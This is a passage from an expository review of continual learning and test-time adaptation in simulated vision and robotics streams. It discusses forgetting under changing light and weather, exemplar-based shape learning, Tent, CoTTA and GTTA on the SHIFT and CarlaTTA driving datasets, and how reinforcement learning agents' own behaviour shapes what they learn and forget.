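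| Level just learned (lux) | Original pictures | Colour ratios | Local binary patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.8 | 99.20 | 98.66 | 99.18 |
| 19.2 | 97.11 | 98.61 | 99.27 |
| 9.6 | 93.55 | 98.61 | 99.26 |
| 2.4 | 91.55 | 97.56 | 99.42 |
| 1.2 | 90.89 | 95.28 | 99.40 |

These averages understate the forgetting. If the network got 99 per cent right at the darkest level after training, it got only about 89 per cent right at the four brighter ones.

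The first transform replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with ratios between them. For red, the formula is

c₁ = arctan(R / max(G, B)),

and the other two colours have matching formulas. A pixel with the values (120, 80, 40) has a red ratio of 120/80 = 1.5. If the light falls until the values are (30, 20, 10), the ratio is still 1.5. This works as long as the light is white and keeps its colour, as it did in the stream.

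Over-exposure distorts the colour ratios. If the true values are (360, 240, 120) but the file can store nothing above 255, the red-to-green ratio becomes 255/240, or about 1.06, instead of 1.5. Hess and colleagues attribute the weaker result of this transform to over-exposure at the brightest level. Rounding may also contribute, because accuracy fell mainly at the two darkest levels. When the stored values are 6 and 4, an error of one unit in the smaller value changes the ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. The runs varied by roughly two points either way, so the final lead of 4.4 points over the original pictures is probably real but imprecise. Naive training with colour ratios still matched or beat some of the methods designed to prevent forgetting.

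Local binary patterns discard even more information. For each pixel, the transform records only whether each neighbour is brighter or darker. If a pixel has the value 50 and three neighbours have 60, 40 and 55, the pattern is brighter, darker, brighter. Halving the light halves all four values and leaves the pattern unchanged. The researchers compared each pixel with 24 neighbours within a radius of three pixels, which was the first setting they tried. The transformed pictures looked nearly identical at all five light levels, so the network had almost nothing to learn or forget after the first stage.

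Both transforms were more than twenty years old. Hess and colleagues had changed only the intensity of the light, so they knew what kind of transform to look for. With footage of a real evening, they could not have identified a particular remedy from a fall from 99 to 91 per cent.

Still, they chose the remedy knowing the answer, and the same approach is harder to apply to the weather stream because no simple comparison of neighbouring pixels removes puddles or drops on the lens. Real cameras also produce noise in dim light, which can reverse the comparison between two nearly equal pixels. Local binary patterns would therefore probably work less well on a real street at dusk.

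### Five hundred tasks of new shapes

The street streams have four or five stages, whereas Dziadzio and colleagues used their shape generator to build a stream of 500 tasks, each with ten new shapes, to find out which methods keep working over many tasks. Every shape appeared in all combinations of five sizes, five orientations, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, giving 625 pictures per shape and 6,250 per task. The learner trained on 6,000 of them and had to name the shape, choosing among all the shapes introduced so far. Except in one experiment with a pretrained model, the network was ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and it trained on each task until it stopped improving.

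The three regularisation methods from the street experiments deteriorated rapidly after only ten tasks. The researchers changed the penalty strength for two of them, but this made no difference.

Replay stayed accurate longer than the other methods, but with a memory of 20,000 pictures, its accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks and had dropped considerably by the end, even though it used twice as much computation. The memory must cover more shapes as the stream goes on, so it can hold 50 pictures of each shape after 40 tasks but only four after 500. A larger memory would postpone the problem without solving it, because a network with a fixed computing budget can revisit only a fraction of what it has stored.

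A refined version called dark experience replay also stores the network's earlier outputs for the saved pictures and trains the network to reproduce them. With 5,000 stored pictures it did better than plain replay with the same memory, but its accuracy had fallen to 40 per cent after 200 tasks. Dziadzio and colleagues describe such results as a breakdown, which is fair if the aim is lifelong learning. By then, though, the network had to choose among 2,000 shapes with about two and a half stored pictures of each, and guessing would have been right 0.05 per cent of the time.

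Dziadzio and colleagues also tested Learning to Prompt, a method that keeps a large pretrained image network fixed and trains only a small set of additional inputs, called prompts. The network had 86 million weights and was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After 20 passes over the first task, it classified fewer than 60 per cent of the pictures correctly, and its accuracy then fell quickly over the 100 tasks of the test. The weak start shows that this is partly a failure to learn, since no later task had yet caused forgetting. The test pictures were black-and-white blobs, which have little in common with photographs. Dziadzio and colleagues argue that standard tests make pretrained models look better than they are because the categories in those tests largely overlap with the pretraining data. In a further test, now only of historical interest, GPT-4 had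 to match a rotated and shifted shape to the right original. It did better than chance when it had few options, but it was not reliable.

### Undoing the transformation

Dziadzio and colleagues propose an alternative that separates what a learner must memorise from what it can learn once and reuse. In their stream, the outline of each shape has to be memorised, while rotation, shifting and scaling work the same way for every shape. Their method has three steps:

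1. When a new shape arrives, the program stores a single picture of it, called an exemplar, which shows the shape upright, centred and at a standard size.
2. A network learns to estimate how any picture of a shape differs from its exemplar in size, angle and position. The generator recorded these values when it drew the picture, so the correct answer is always available, and training reduces the squared error of the estimate.
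3. To name a shape, the program reverses the estimated transformation and compares the result, pixel by pixel, with every stored exemplar. The nearest one determines the answer.

Gradient training does not change the list of shapes, so learning a new shape cannot overwrite an old one. The network also does the same job throughout the stream, because estimating the angle of one shape is much like estimating the angle of another. Every task therefore gives it more training for that job, and accuracy improved over time even when the network saw each picture only once. After 500 tasks, the method had stored 5,000 pictures, a quarter as many as the largest replay memory held.

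The researchers then evaluated the method on shapes that the network had never trained on. After 200 tasks, they added one exemplar for each new shape and tested whether the program could identify rotated, shifted and rescaled versions. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Exemplars in memory | 10 new shapes | 100 new shapes | 1,000 new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes only | 100 | 98 | 95 |
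| New shapes and the 2,000 old ones | 96 | 95 | 93 |

In the hardest case, the program chose among 3,000 shapes and had one picture of each. It also detected fairly well when a shape was missing from its memory, using the rule that a shape is probably new if its best match is hardly better than its second best. Over a range of thresholds for "hardly better", this rule scored 0.92 out of 1 on a combined measure of how many new shapes it caught and how often its alarms were correct.

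The comparison favours the exemplar method, which trains on the true size, angle and position of every picture and receives a clean exemplar of every shape, whereas the regularisation and replay methods receive only the name of the shape. It is also designed for shapes that change only in these ways. To see how much the factor values matter, Dziadzio and colleagues trained a network without them. This network also kept one exemplar per shape, and it learned to represent each picture similarly to its exemplar and differently from pictures of other shapes. Its accuracy was still well above chance after 1,000 shapes, but it declined steadily. The exemplar method's success therefore comes partly from storing exemplars and partly from learning to undo the transformation.

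Real photographs do not come with a record of their factor values, and there is no obvious standard view of a tree. The researchers acknowledge both problems and present the method as a proof of concept. They suggest weaker sources of guidance, such as pictures paired with text. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes another option, which is to generate several variations of a picture and use large pretrained models to select the one that looks most typical. This needs no training on factor values, but it depends on what counts as typical for the pretrained models.

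A related idea has had some success on rendered three-dimensional scenes. Banayeeanzade and Rostami (2025), in *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget*, built a stream in which a class is an arrangement of coloured objects, for example a red triangle to the right of an orange one in their simpler two-dimensional version. Their program detects the objects and stores one diagram per class of what stands where. A second, ordinary network handles the latest task. The rendered stream had ten tasks of ten classes, and all the learners used a pretrained image network that stayed fixed. Accuracies are in per cent:

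| Learner | All tasks, at the end | Each task, just after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 19.2 | 92.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 27.1 | 90.8 |
| Replay | 31.4 | 83.2 |
| Diagrams only | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Diagrams and network | 68.4 | 90.8 |
| Joint training | 94.5 | – |

Naive training ended with about 11 per cent accuracy on the nine earlier tasks, little better than guessing among each task's ten classes. Keeping the pretrained network fixed did not prevent this, because the layers trained on top of it forgot almost everything. The diagrams lose no accuracy over time because the object detector is assumed never to change, but they were right only about two times in three. The combined system improves on the diagrams almost entirely on the latest task, and it has to be told whether a test picture belongs to that task. Like the exemplar method, it also needs advance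 knowledge of how the scenes are put together.

### Retaining the wrong rule

A network can score well on every earlier stage without having learned the rule the researcher intended. Busch and colleagues tested this with their rendered scenes, in which the true rule never changes but each of three stages adds its own misleading cue (a blue, a metal or a large object). In the separate version of the stream, each cue appears only in its own stage. In the overlapping version, blue objects may also appear in the second and third stages, in both positive and negative images. After training, they tested ResNet-18 on images without any planted cue, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

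| Training | Separate cues: first stage, at the end | Separate cues: images without cues | Overlapping cues: first stage, at the end | Overlapping cues: images without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Replay, 100 stored images | 100.0 | 50.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| Stage by stage, keeping all data | 100.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Joint | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 95.7 |

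With separate cues, replay looks perfect by the usual measures because it retained the first stage completely, but its accuracy was no better than chance once the cues were removed. Joint training failed in the same way, because the rule "blue, metal or large" fits all the training data. Training on images without cues gave 97 per cent accuracy, so the network could learn the true rule.

When the cues overlap, the shortcut no longer fits all the data, and joint training found a rule close to the true one. The network trained on the stages in order ended 23 points lower, even though its training set kept every earlier image and ended up the same as in joint training. It probably learned "blue" as its answer during the first stage, and the later stages did not fully undo that.

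For the joint-training reference, some studies start from scratch and others continue from the previous stage's weights while the data accumulate. Here the two gave 95.7 and 72.6 per cent, so a paper needs to state which one it used. The effect may depend on the network, however. Busch and colleagues also tried a model that first describes each object's properties and then reasons about them, and it scored almost the same with joint training (70.8 per cent) as stage by stage (69.9 per cent).

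### Pretrained models

Most current systems start from a model pretrained on large amounts of data, unlike the four-layer network on the simulated street. Pretraining reduces forgetting in some controlled streams but not in others.

Pretraining gave little protection in a driving study by Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025), *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*. They trained a 101-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet, to label every pixel of street scenes from SHIFT, a dataset recorded in CARLA. The network learned clear day, night, fog, rain and overcast in turn. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes and given as a percentage.

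| Condition | Separate network per condition | Naive training, after all five | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 83.6 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Night | 77.8 | 29.5 | 78.4 |
| Fog | 78.5 | 55.9 | 81.1 |
| Rain | 84.1 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| Overcast | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.5 |

The network lost 48 points on night scenes but only 9 on day scenes, although it trained on day first. The three stages after night were all daytime scenes, so the network continued to train on daylight. Time since training on a condition was therefore a poor predictor of forgetting. The night loss is also far larger than the eight points that the small network lost in dimming light. The two studies differ in too many ways to name one cause, but labelling every pixel of a night scene is much harder than naming a centred object, and the easier task may have made forgetting look milder than it is.

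Muralidhara and colleagues avoided the loss by keeping a separate network for each condition. They also trained a tiny autoencoder for each condition to reproduce its pictures, and for each new picture they used the network whose autoencoder reproduced it best. This picked the right network only 77 per cent of the time, but most mistakes were between conditions that look alike, where either network does well. The average score was 81.5, against 82.6 for joint training. The method needs another network for every condition, so the number grows quickly when combinations such as foggy nights and rainy dusks are added.

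Results for robot models are more favourable. Vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, gives them household tasks in sequence, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing pretrained models with networks whose vision and action parts start from scratch. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting on three sets of LIBERO tasks when a model continued training with no added method, using reinforcement learning to learn from the outcomes of its own attempts. If these results hold generally, this kind of naive training, for decades the baseline that other methods were expected to beat, is a serious competitor for such models.

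Results differ when the stream is less orderly. In *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), LIBERO tasks overlap and return without clear boundaries, and each piece of data appears only once. The paper's method leaves the pretrained model largely unchanged and trains small added modules, with a router that picks one for each input. Its final success rates were 79 to 95 per cent on four sets of tasks. The best competing method without replay scored 50 to 59 percentage points lower on every set, with about 34 per cent on the tasks that test spatial relations.

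Yan and colleagues show that the competitors' low final scores in a single pass were at least partly due to forgetting, and not only to a failure to learn the tasks properly in the first place. A robot trained with elastic weight consolidation could carry out a task immediately after learning it, but after later training it reached for the wrong object instead of a chocolate pudding. The studies differ in their models, training signals and amount of practice per task, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains their disagreement. A test that changed only the stream, from separate tasks with many passes to overlapping tasks with one, would help to explain it.

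A robot that forgets nothing may still fail at its tasks when the surroundings change, as image classifiers did when they relied on misleading cues. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this problem in pretrained robot models. To check for it on a simulated stream, researchers can repeat the earliest tasks at the end with a new camera angle, new lighting or a differently worded instruction, and compare the success rate with that on the original versions.

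## Results for models that adapt while in use

The networks that trained on one stage after another had labels for all their pictures, but in test-time adaptation a network has no labels and has to train on its own predictions. Results on SHIFT and CarlaTTA, two datasets made with CARLA, show how much accuracy this recovers as light and weather change. The SHIFT results also show what happens when the original conditions return.

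### Adapting without labels

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal signals in a steady range. Such a layer treats each channel separately, a channel being the output of one pattern detector. It converts a value g into

ĝ = γ · (g − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights that the network learns. After ordinary training, the network keeps the μ and σ of its training images and goes on using them.

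Suppose a channel responds to edges, and in daylight its outputs have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A kerb produces 60, which is normalised to (60 − 50) / 10 = 1. At dusk all the outputs halve, so the mean is 25, the standard deviation is 5 and the kerb produces 30. Normalising with the stored daytime statistics gives (30 − 50) / 10 = −2, as if there were no edge. Normalising with the dusk image's statistics gives (30 − 25) / 5 = 1 again. Recalculating the mean and standard deviation therefore undoes part of a change in conditions without any training.

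Tent adds a training step. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey of the field, describe a procedure that amounts to this loop:

1. The network processes the new images with μ and σ from those images.
2. The program calculates the entropy of the predictions.
3. One step of gradient descent changes γ and β to lower the entropy. All other weights, more than 99 per cent of the total, stay fixed.
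4. The next images arrive, and the loop continues from the new γ and β.

To see what the entropy step does, take two classes, car and tree. Let p be the probability of "car" and z = log(p / (1 − p)) the network's score for it. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z · p(1 − p), so a step of size α acting directly on the score would give

z_new = z + α · z · p(1 − p).

The step raises positive scores and lowers negative ones further, which strengthens the network's current prediction whether it is right or wrong. All pixels and classes share γ and β, so a mistake in one part of the image can also cause errors in later predictions elsewhere.

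Self-training has the same weakness. It uses the network's most probable class as a pseudo-label and trains the network on it as if it were correct. With two classes, the push on the score is 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the chosen class. The push is 0.45 for a prediction at 55 per cent and 0.05 for one at 95 per cent, so the least certain predictions, which are the most likely to be wrong, change the network most. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2022), in *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*, give this as one reason errors build up. They discard pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold that moves with the network's recent confidence.

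Slow change should help both approaches. A network that labels light fog mostly correctly can use those labels to prepare for medium fog, but if the stream jumps straight to dense fog, most of its labels may be wrong. Even with slow change, some errors from every step stay in the weights. Marsden and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, to CIFAR-100 photographs. They applied each kind in turn at full strength and never reset the network to its original weights. On the first kind, Tent got 37.2 per cent wrong, compared with 42.1 per cent for recalculating μ and σ alone. On the last kind, Tent got 90.4 per cent wrong, compared with 41.2 per cent for recalculating alone. Tent's average error over the whole stream was 60.9 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for a network that did not adapt.

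Mixing labelled images from the original training data into the updates cut Tent's average error to 31.2 per cent, but a system in use may no longer have those images. The survey lists Tent's error as 34.2 per cent on the same benchmark with the same type of network. A different learning rate or a reset between kinds of damage might explain the gap. Until someone explains it, a single published score for Tent is weak evidence.

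Marsden and colleagues also let each kind of damage build up and fade again through five levels. Tent's error at the highest level rose to 75.9 per cent, while the error of CoTTA, another method, fell from 32.5 to 28.3 per cent. CoTTA takes its pseudo-labels from a "teacher", a slowly changing average of the network's past weights, and at each step resets a few randomly chosen weights to their original values. The gradual stream was also nine times as long, so Tent had much more time to accumulate errors.

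### How SHIFT changes the weather

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving dataset recorded at eight locations in CARLA, with labels for every frame. Most of it consists of 4,250 sequences of 50 seconds in which conditions stay fixed. For each sequence, the program chose the time of day, the weather and the density of vehicles and pedestrians independently, with every option equally likely. Researchers can therefore vary the amount of data by taking random subsets, which all have about the same mix of conditions.

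In another 600 sequences, conditions drift. Most start on a clear day, move towards night, rain, fog or overcast skies, and return to the starting conditions, while the other factors stay constant. Some sequences are 10 or 100 times as long as the shortest, so the same change happens 10 or 100 times more slowly.

The paper gives two versions of the numbers:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
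| Shortest length | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Sequences of that length | 500 | 300, plus 150 in which several factors drift together |
| 10 times as long | 80 | 120 |
| 100 times as long | 20 | 30 |

Both columns add up to 600. The paper's comparison with other datasets lists the longest sequence as 33 minutes, which is 100 × 20 seconds and matches the appendix. The overall total is 5,250 sequences in the main text and 4,850 in the comparison. Only 4,850 is the sum of 4,250 and 600. The download tool, SysCV's *SHIFT Dataset DevKit* (2022), offers all three lengths without listing how many sequences there are of each. Anyone who uses the dataset should count the files and report the number.

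The speed of the drift also varies within a sequence. On the way to heavy rain, the rainfall setting rises from 0 to 50 per cent in the first fifth of the drift and from 50 to 100 per cent in the remaining four fifths, so it changes four times as fast at first. Cloud, puddles and a little fog increase with the rain, so the sequence does not isolate the effect of falling rain.

The "day to night" sequences are mostly daylight with a moving sun. The sun sinks at a constant rate from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon, so it is below the horizon for only 5/95 of each sequence. That is about one second if the shortest sequences last 20 seconds, and under two minutes in the longest.

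### What fog, rain and night cost

Sun and colleagues trained networks on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. For segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, they report the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the class-averaged overlap score that Muralidhara and colleagues also used. For one class,

IoU = correctly labelled pixels / (correctly labelled + wrongly included + missed pixels).

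If pedestrians cover 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900, 700 of them correctly, the score is 700 / (700 + 200 + 300), or 58 per cent. A class that covers few pixels counts as much as the road, so a network cannot score well by labelling only large surfaces correctly.

The segmentation network scored 83.6 per cent on clear days, 62.4 in fog, 54.6 in rain and 42.8 at night. A network that draws boxes around objects, scored on a different scale, fell from 46.9 on clear days to 41.3 in rain and 21.0 in fog. Rain therefore reduced accuracy more than fog did for labelling pixels, but less for detecting objects. Puddles may change the look of the road surface without hiding the cars on it, while fog hides distant cars, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

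The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy with unlabelled images from the new condition. Their method needed those images in advance, along with the labelled clear-day images, so the network was not yet adapting while in use. They tested direct adaptation, from clear day straight to the new condition, and stepwise adaptation, through intermediate conditions such as light rain before heavy rain.

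| New condition | No adaptation | Direct | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 59.1 | 57.3 |

Stepwise adaptation recovered about a third of the loss in rain but only a ninth of the loss at night. The network that Muralidhara and colleagues trained on labelled night scenes from SHIFT scored 77.8, so much of the night loss is recoverable in principle. Their set-up differed, so the comparison is approximate.

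Both kinds of adaptation hurt performance in fog, and stepwise adaptation hurt it more. Intermediate steps seem to magnify the effect of adaptation, whether it helps or hurts. This would happen if each step builds on the predictions of the last, as it does in self-training. A developer without labelled foggy images could not detect the damage directly.

### Out to the dark and back

Sun and colleagues applied Tent to every frame of the drifting sequences, starting each sequence with the original clear-day network. They compared this with direct and stepwise training on the same footage, which they cut into 20 stages from day to night. Tent did best when only a few sequences were available. Stepwise training beat direct training at every amount of data and overtook Tent when there was more footage. Tent therefore suits a car that meets an unfamiliar condition before anyone has collected footage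 of it.

The best learning rate was lower when the drift was slower. This is probably partly because a sequence 100 times as long also has 100 times as many updates, which move the weights much further at a high rate. Updating on only every hundredth frame of the slowest sequences would test this by equalising the number of updates.

The researchers also tracked the network's performance on clear day and on the target condition while it adapted. As it adapted to the target condition, its score there rose and its clear-day score fell. In the shortest sequences, the learning rate that was best for the target caused the largest drop in its clear-day score. The network kept adapting when the stream returned to clear day, but its clear-day accuracy did not recover. Sun and colleagues conclude that a network adapted in this way is not safe to use in its original conditions.

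The lasting damage is probably in the scale and shift parameters, γ and β. If the segmentation version follows the original Tent, the normalisation statistics μ and σ are computed from the current frame, so they return to their daytime values as soon as daylight returns. Only γ and β retain changes from earlier in the drive. Minimising entropy doesn't restore their old values, because a network can be just as confident with the new ones.

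Tent would have looked successful if the stream had ended at night. Separate clear-day images could reveal the loss in daytime performance, but the stream has to return to daylight to test whether the network recovers. On a real road, the next morning's drive may differ in traffic, route and season, and any of these could lower the score. SHIFT keeps the other settings constant and includes each sun angle once on the way to night and once on the way back. If the scores at the same angle differ over many sequences, the network's history is the likely cause. Long drives in constant clear weather would be a useful addition, since thousands of unlabelled updates might do harm even when conditions stay the same.

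### CarlaTTA

Marsden and colleagues recorded CarlaTTA because the driving datasets they knew had fixed conditions within each sequence. Their network trained on 3,500 labelled images of a city at noon in clear weather, and on new images of this kind it scored 78.4 per cent mIoU. It then met five streams without labels:

- In "day to night" the sun completes one full cycle over 1,200 images.
- In "clear to fog" cloud and fog density increase.
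- In "clear to rain" cloud, rainfall, puddles and surface wetness increase.
- "Dynamic" combines all these changes over several cycles and 6,000 images, which produces new effects such as lights reflected on a wet road at night.
- "Highway" has the same weather as "dynamic", but the car leaves the city for a motorway, comes back and leaves again.

The sun drops to 90 degrees below the horizon, so the night is much longer and deeper than in SHIFT's drifting sequences. The "Highway" stream also changes the label frequencies, because a motorway has a different mix of objects from a city street. For this stream, the researchers used other towns and trained a separate network on city scenes only.

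The table gives mIoU over each whole stream, including its clear parts, so the scores are not comparable with SHIFT's scores for single conditions.

| Method | Day to night | Clear to fog | Clear to rain | Dynamic | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.4 | 52.8 | 71.8 | 46.6 | 28.7 |
| μ and σ from the current image | 62.0 | 56.8 | 71.4 | 52.6 | 32.8 |
| 90% stored, 10% current | 62.7 | 56.5 | 72.8 | 52.1 | 37.2 |
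| Running average of μ and σ | 63.4 | 58.3 | 73.4 | 53.9 | 31.9 |
| Tent | 61.5 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 50.3 | 32.0 |
| CoTTA | 61.4 | 56.8 | 70.7 | 46.4 | 33.8 |
| Self-training | 63.2 | 54.1 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 33.2 |
| Style transfer | 66.0 | 62.2 | 74.6 | 59.1 | 41.9 |
| GTTA | 66.7 | 61.6 | 74.7 | 60.3 | 44.8 |

Tent did worse on all five streams than recalculating the normalisation statistics μ and σ alone. Its entropy step, the part that learns, lowered performance by 0.5 to 2.3 points, with the largest drop on the long "dynamic" stream. Resetting Tent after every image removed nearly all of the drop, but also any benefit from learning. Comparing Tent only with an unadapted network can therefore make a gain from recalculating μ and σ look like a gain from entropy minimisation.

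CoTTA, which did well on damaged photographs, fell slightly below the unadapted network on "dynamic". Marsden and colleagues attribute this to the teacher lagging behind the current conditions. The survey gives 0.999 as the typical share of the teacher's weights kept at each step, so the teacher takes about 690 updates to replace half of its old weights. A day and night in "dynamic" last about 1,200 images, so by midnight the teacher would still consist largely of daytime weights.

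GTTA, the method that Marsden and colleagues propose, avoids relying entirely on its own predictions. It takes a labelled clear-day image and gives it the style of the current one by rescaling the features inside a separate network:

new feature = σ_current · (feature − μ_clear) / σ_clear + μ_current.

This is the normalisation from the kerb example, followed by its reverse. The daytime kerb value of 60 becomes 5 × (60 − 50) / 10 + 25 = 30, the value of a kerb at dusk. The network trains first on a dusk-like picture with correct labels, then on the real dusk image with pseudo-labels. One of the two labelled images in each update takes the style of an earlier condition, in case that condition returns.

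Style transfer alone provides most of GTTA's gain, and in fog it did slightly better than style transfer combined with pseudo-labels. Unlike Tent and CoTTA, GTTA has to keep labelled training images at hand, so its lead mainly reflects the value of correct labels. The GTTA paper argues that the original data are usually available, which may be true for the company that built the system.

On "highway", the running average was among the worst ways to adjust μ and σ, although it was the best on the other streams. Both values depend on a frame's content as well as its appearance. A frame full of motorway and sky has a different mean from a city street in the same light, and normalising by that mean probably removes information about the scene. Keeping 90 per cent of the stored values limited this effect. But weather, scenery and label frequencies all change in this stream, so their contributions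 can't be separated. A motorway drive in constant clear weather would help to isolate the effect of weather.

Marsden and colleagues also tested GTTA with conditions changing at different speeds, by skipping images or rendering more of them, and scored every version on the same images. On "dynamic", it scored 53.0 per cent at four times the normal speed, 55.6 at normal speed, 57.0 at half speed and 56.3 at a quarter. When "day to night" began abruptly at sunset, GTTA scored 59.7 per cent, compared with 54.3 for the running average and 43.8 without adaptation. When conditions never changed, GTTA scored 77.9 per cent, only half a point below the unadapted network's 78.4. They did not report the same test for Tent, the method that damaged its network in SHIFT.

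### Newer methods and longer streams

By 2026 there were dozens of methods for continual test-time adaptation. In their survey, Maharana and colleagues praise SHIFT as a step towards realistic tests, but their results tables cover damaged photographs and real driving photographs, not SHIFT or CarlaTTA. The survey therefore doesn't show which method now leads on a controlled driving stream. GTTA led on CarlaTTA in 2022, against the methods of that time.

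The closest substitute in the survey is a test that takes a network trained on clear streets through real fog, night, rain and snow ten times. The unadapted network averaged 56.7 per cent mIoU. Tent did worse, at 54.2, while CoTTA reached 59.3. Hybrid-TTA, a method from 2025, scored highest at 62.2, 0.6 points ahead of the next best. At night Hybrid-TTA scored only 45.5, compared with 40.3 without adaptation. Maharana and colleagues attribute Tent's failure to the network being a transformer, which normalises within each image and so benefits little from corrections across a batch. The table averages the ten rounds, so it doesn't show whether any method got worse from one round to the next.

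Repetition clearly still breaks Tent. After ten rounds of damage to the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs, its error can exceed 50 per cent, while a single round averages about 21. CoTTA and similar methods stay stable because they keep restoring original weights:

weight_new = m · original weight + (1 − m) · adapted weight,

where m is 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability were 1 in 100, each weight would return to its starting value about once every 100 updates. This limits the damage from errors but also erases whatever the network has learned about the night, so the network has to adapt afresh every evening. The survey describes newer work, such as ReservoirTTA, that tries to recognise a returning condition and reuse what the network learned the last time.

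Some recent methods restrict what adaptation can change. In *The Golden Subspace*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze the image network and rescale its final features f along a small number of directions V, in their experiments 64:

adapted feature = f + V(S ⊙ Vᵀf),

where S holds one adjustable number per direction and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With S at zero, the feature is exactly the original one, so a network could in principle return to its daytime behaviour at once. Lai and colleagues report better efficiency, stability and overall performance than earlier methods, including on driving scenes. Whether S does go back towards zero when daylight returns is what a looped stream such as SHIFT's could test.

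Seemingly minor details can also decide whether a long run succeeds. In *Family Matters*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a network to give the same answer when part of an image is missing, and vary only what they remove. On transformers, hiding square patches gave stable results over long streams of damaged photographs, whereas deleting some of the image's spatial frequencies led to collapse. On convolutional networks the difference disappeared. Their method also minimises entropy, and removing that term caused sudden large errors. Entropy minimisation can therefore be useful alongside other objectives, despite Tent's poor record with it alone.

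Most of these results come from streams that are easier to adapt to than real driving footage. The standard test presents types of image damage in a fixed order, with abrupt switches and thousands of images of each type. Maharana and colleagues report that methods generally do worse when conditions change at irregular intervals. They also attribute part of the success of teacher-based methods to batches of 200 varied images. A car's camera delivers one image at a time, nearly identical to the one before.

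## Learners whose actions shape the stream

The recordings in SHIFT are fixed, so a network's predictions as it adapts don't change the next frame. A learner that acts in a simulated world, however, affects what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses, to earn more. The policy determines where the agent goes and therefore what its camera records, so the researcher no longer controls the stream, even while controlling every setting of the simulator.

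### An agent that avoids dark rooms

Take an invented robot that collects objects in a simulated building. Half the rooms are dark. The robot bumps into furniture there and loses points, so it learns to enter a dark room only a tenth as often as a lit one. Partway through the run, the researcher's schedule switches on the lights in half of the dark rooms. If q is the share of rooms that are dark, and e is how often the robot enters a dark room compared with a lit one, the share of dark images in the stream is roughly

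qe / (qe + 1 − q).

| | Half the rooms dark | A quarter of the rooms dark |
|---|---|---|
| Robot enters all rooms equally (e = 1) | 50% | 25% |
| Robot avoids dark rooms (e = 0.1) | 9% | 3% |

The lighting schedule alone would halve the share of dark images, and the robot's avoidance of dark rooms reduces it far more. If the robot later performs badly in the dark, a researcher who considers only the schedule will blame the lighting for a loss caused largely by the robot's own behaviour. Repeating the run without the lighting change would show how much performance the robot loses anyway. The two effects may not be additive, because a building with fewer dark rooms also gives the robot fewer chances to learn that they are worth entering.

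A low score may not mean that the robot has forgotten a skill. It might still be able to collect objects in the dark but turn back at the door, and starting it inside a dark room would reveal this. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes another such case, in which an agent keeps an old skill but cannot tell which goal now applies. This can happen when the same image calls for different actions under different goals.

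### Skills lost without any scheduled change

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, continued to train agents on tasks that stayed the same, so only the agents' behaviour could change the stream. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg from a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained policy could do only the last two. Early in training, the arm rarely got past the first two stages, so it received almost no data from the last two and lost the ability to do them. It ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch.

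The researchers then stored situations from the last two stages and penalised the network when its actions in those situations differed from the pretrained policy's. With this penalty, the arm completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time.

An experiment with the dungeon game NetHack resembles the dark rooms more closely. One level of the game is a puzzle that brings no immediate reward, and the agent lost the ability to solve it while pursuing strategies that brought rewards sooner. To measure the loss, Wołczyk and colleagues started 200 test games at the points where a strong rule-based program had first entered the level, so the agent could not avoid the puzzle.

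An agent's progress affects the order of its training data, and that order can cause forgetting even when the content of the data is fixed. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on problems drawn at random from a fixed set. A problem that a model always or never solves gives no training signal, so the useful problems change as the model improves. They saved the successful answers and trained new copies of the starting model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. For each problem, they measured the drop from the best success rate to the final one.

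The original order caused larger drops in all six combinations of model and subject. The average drop was 7.9 points, compared with 3.6, for one model on mathematics, and 12.4, compared with 4.3, for another on programming. The models trained in the original order also learned more during training but finished with a lower success rate in four of the six cases. These are text problems, so the effect may differ in size in a simulated building.

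### Separating the agent's behaviour from the schedule

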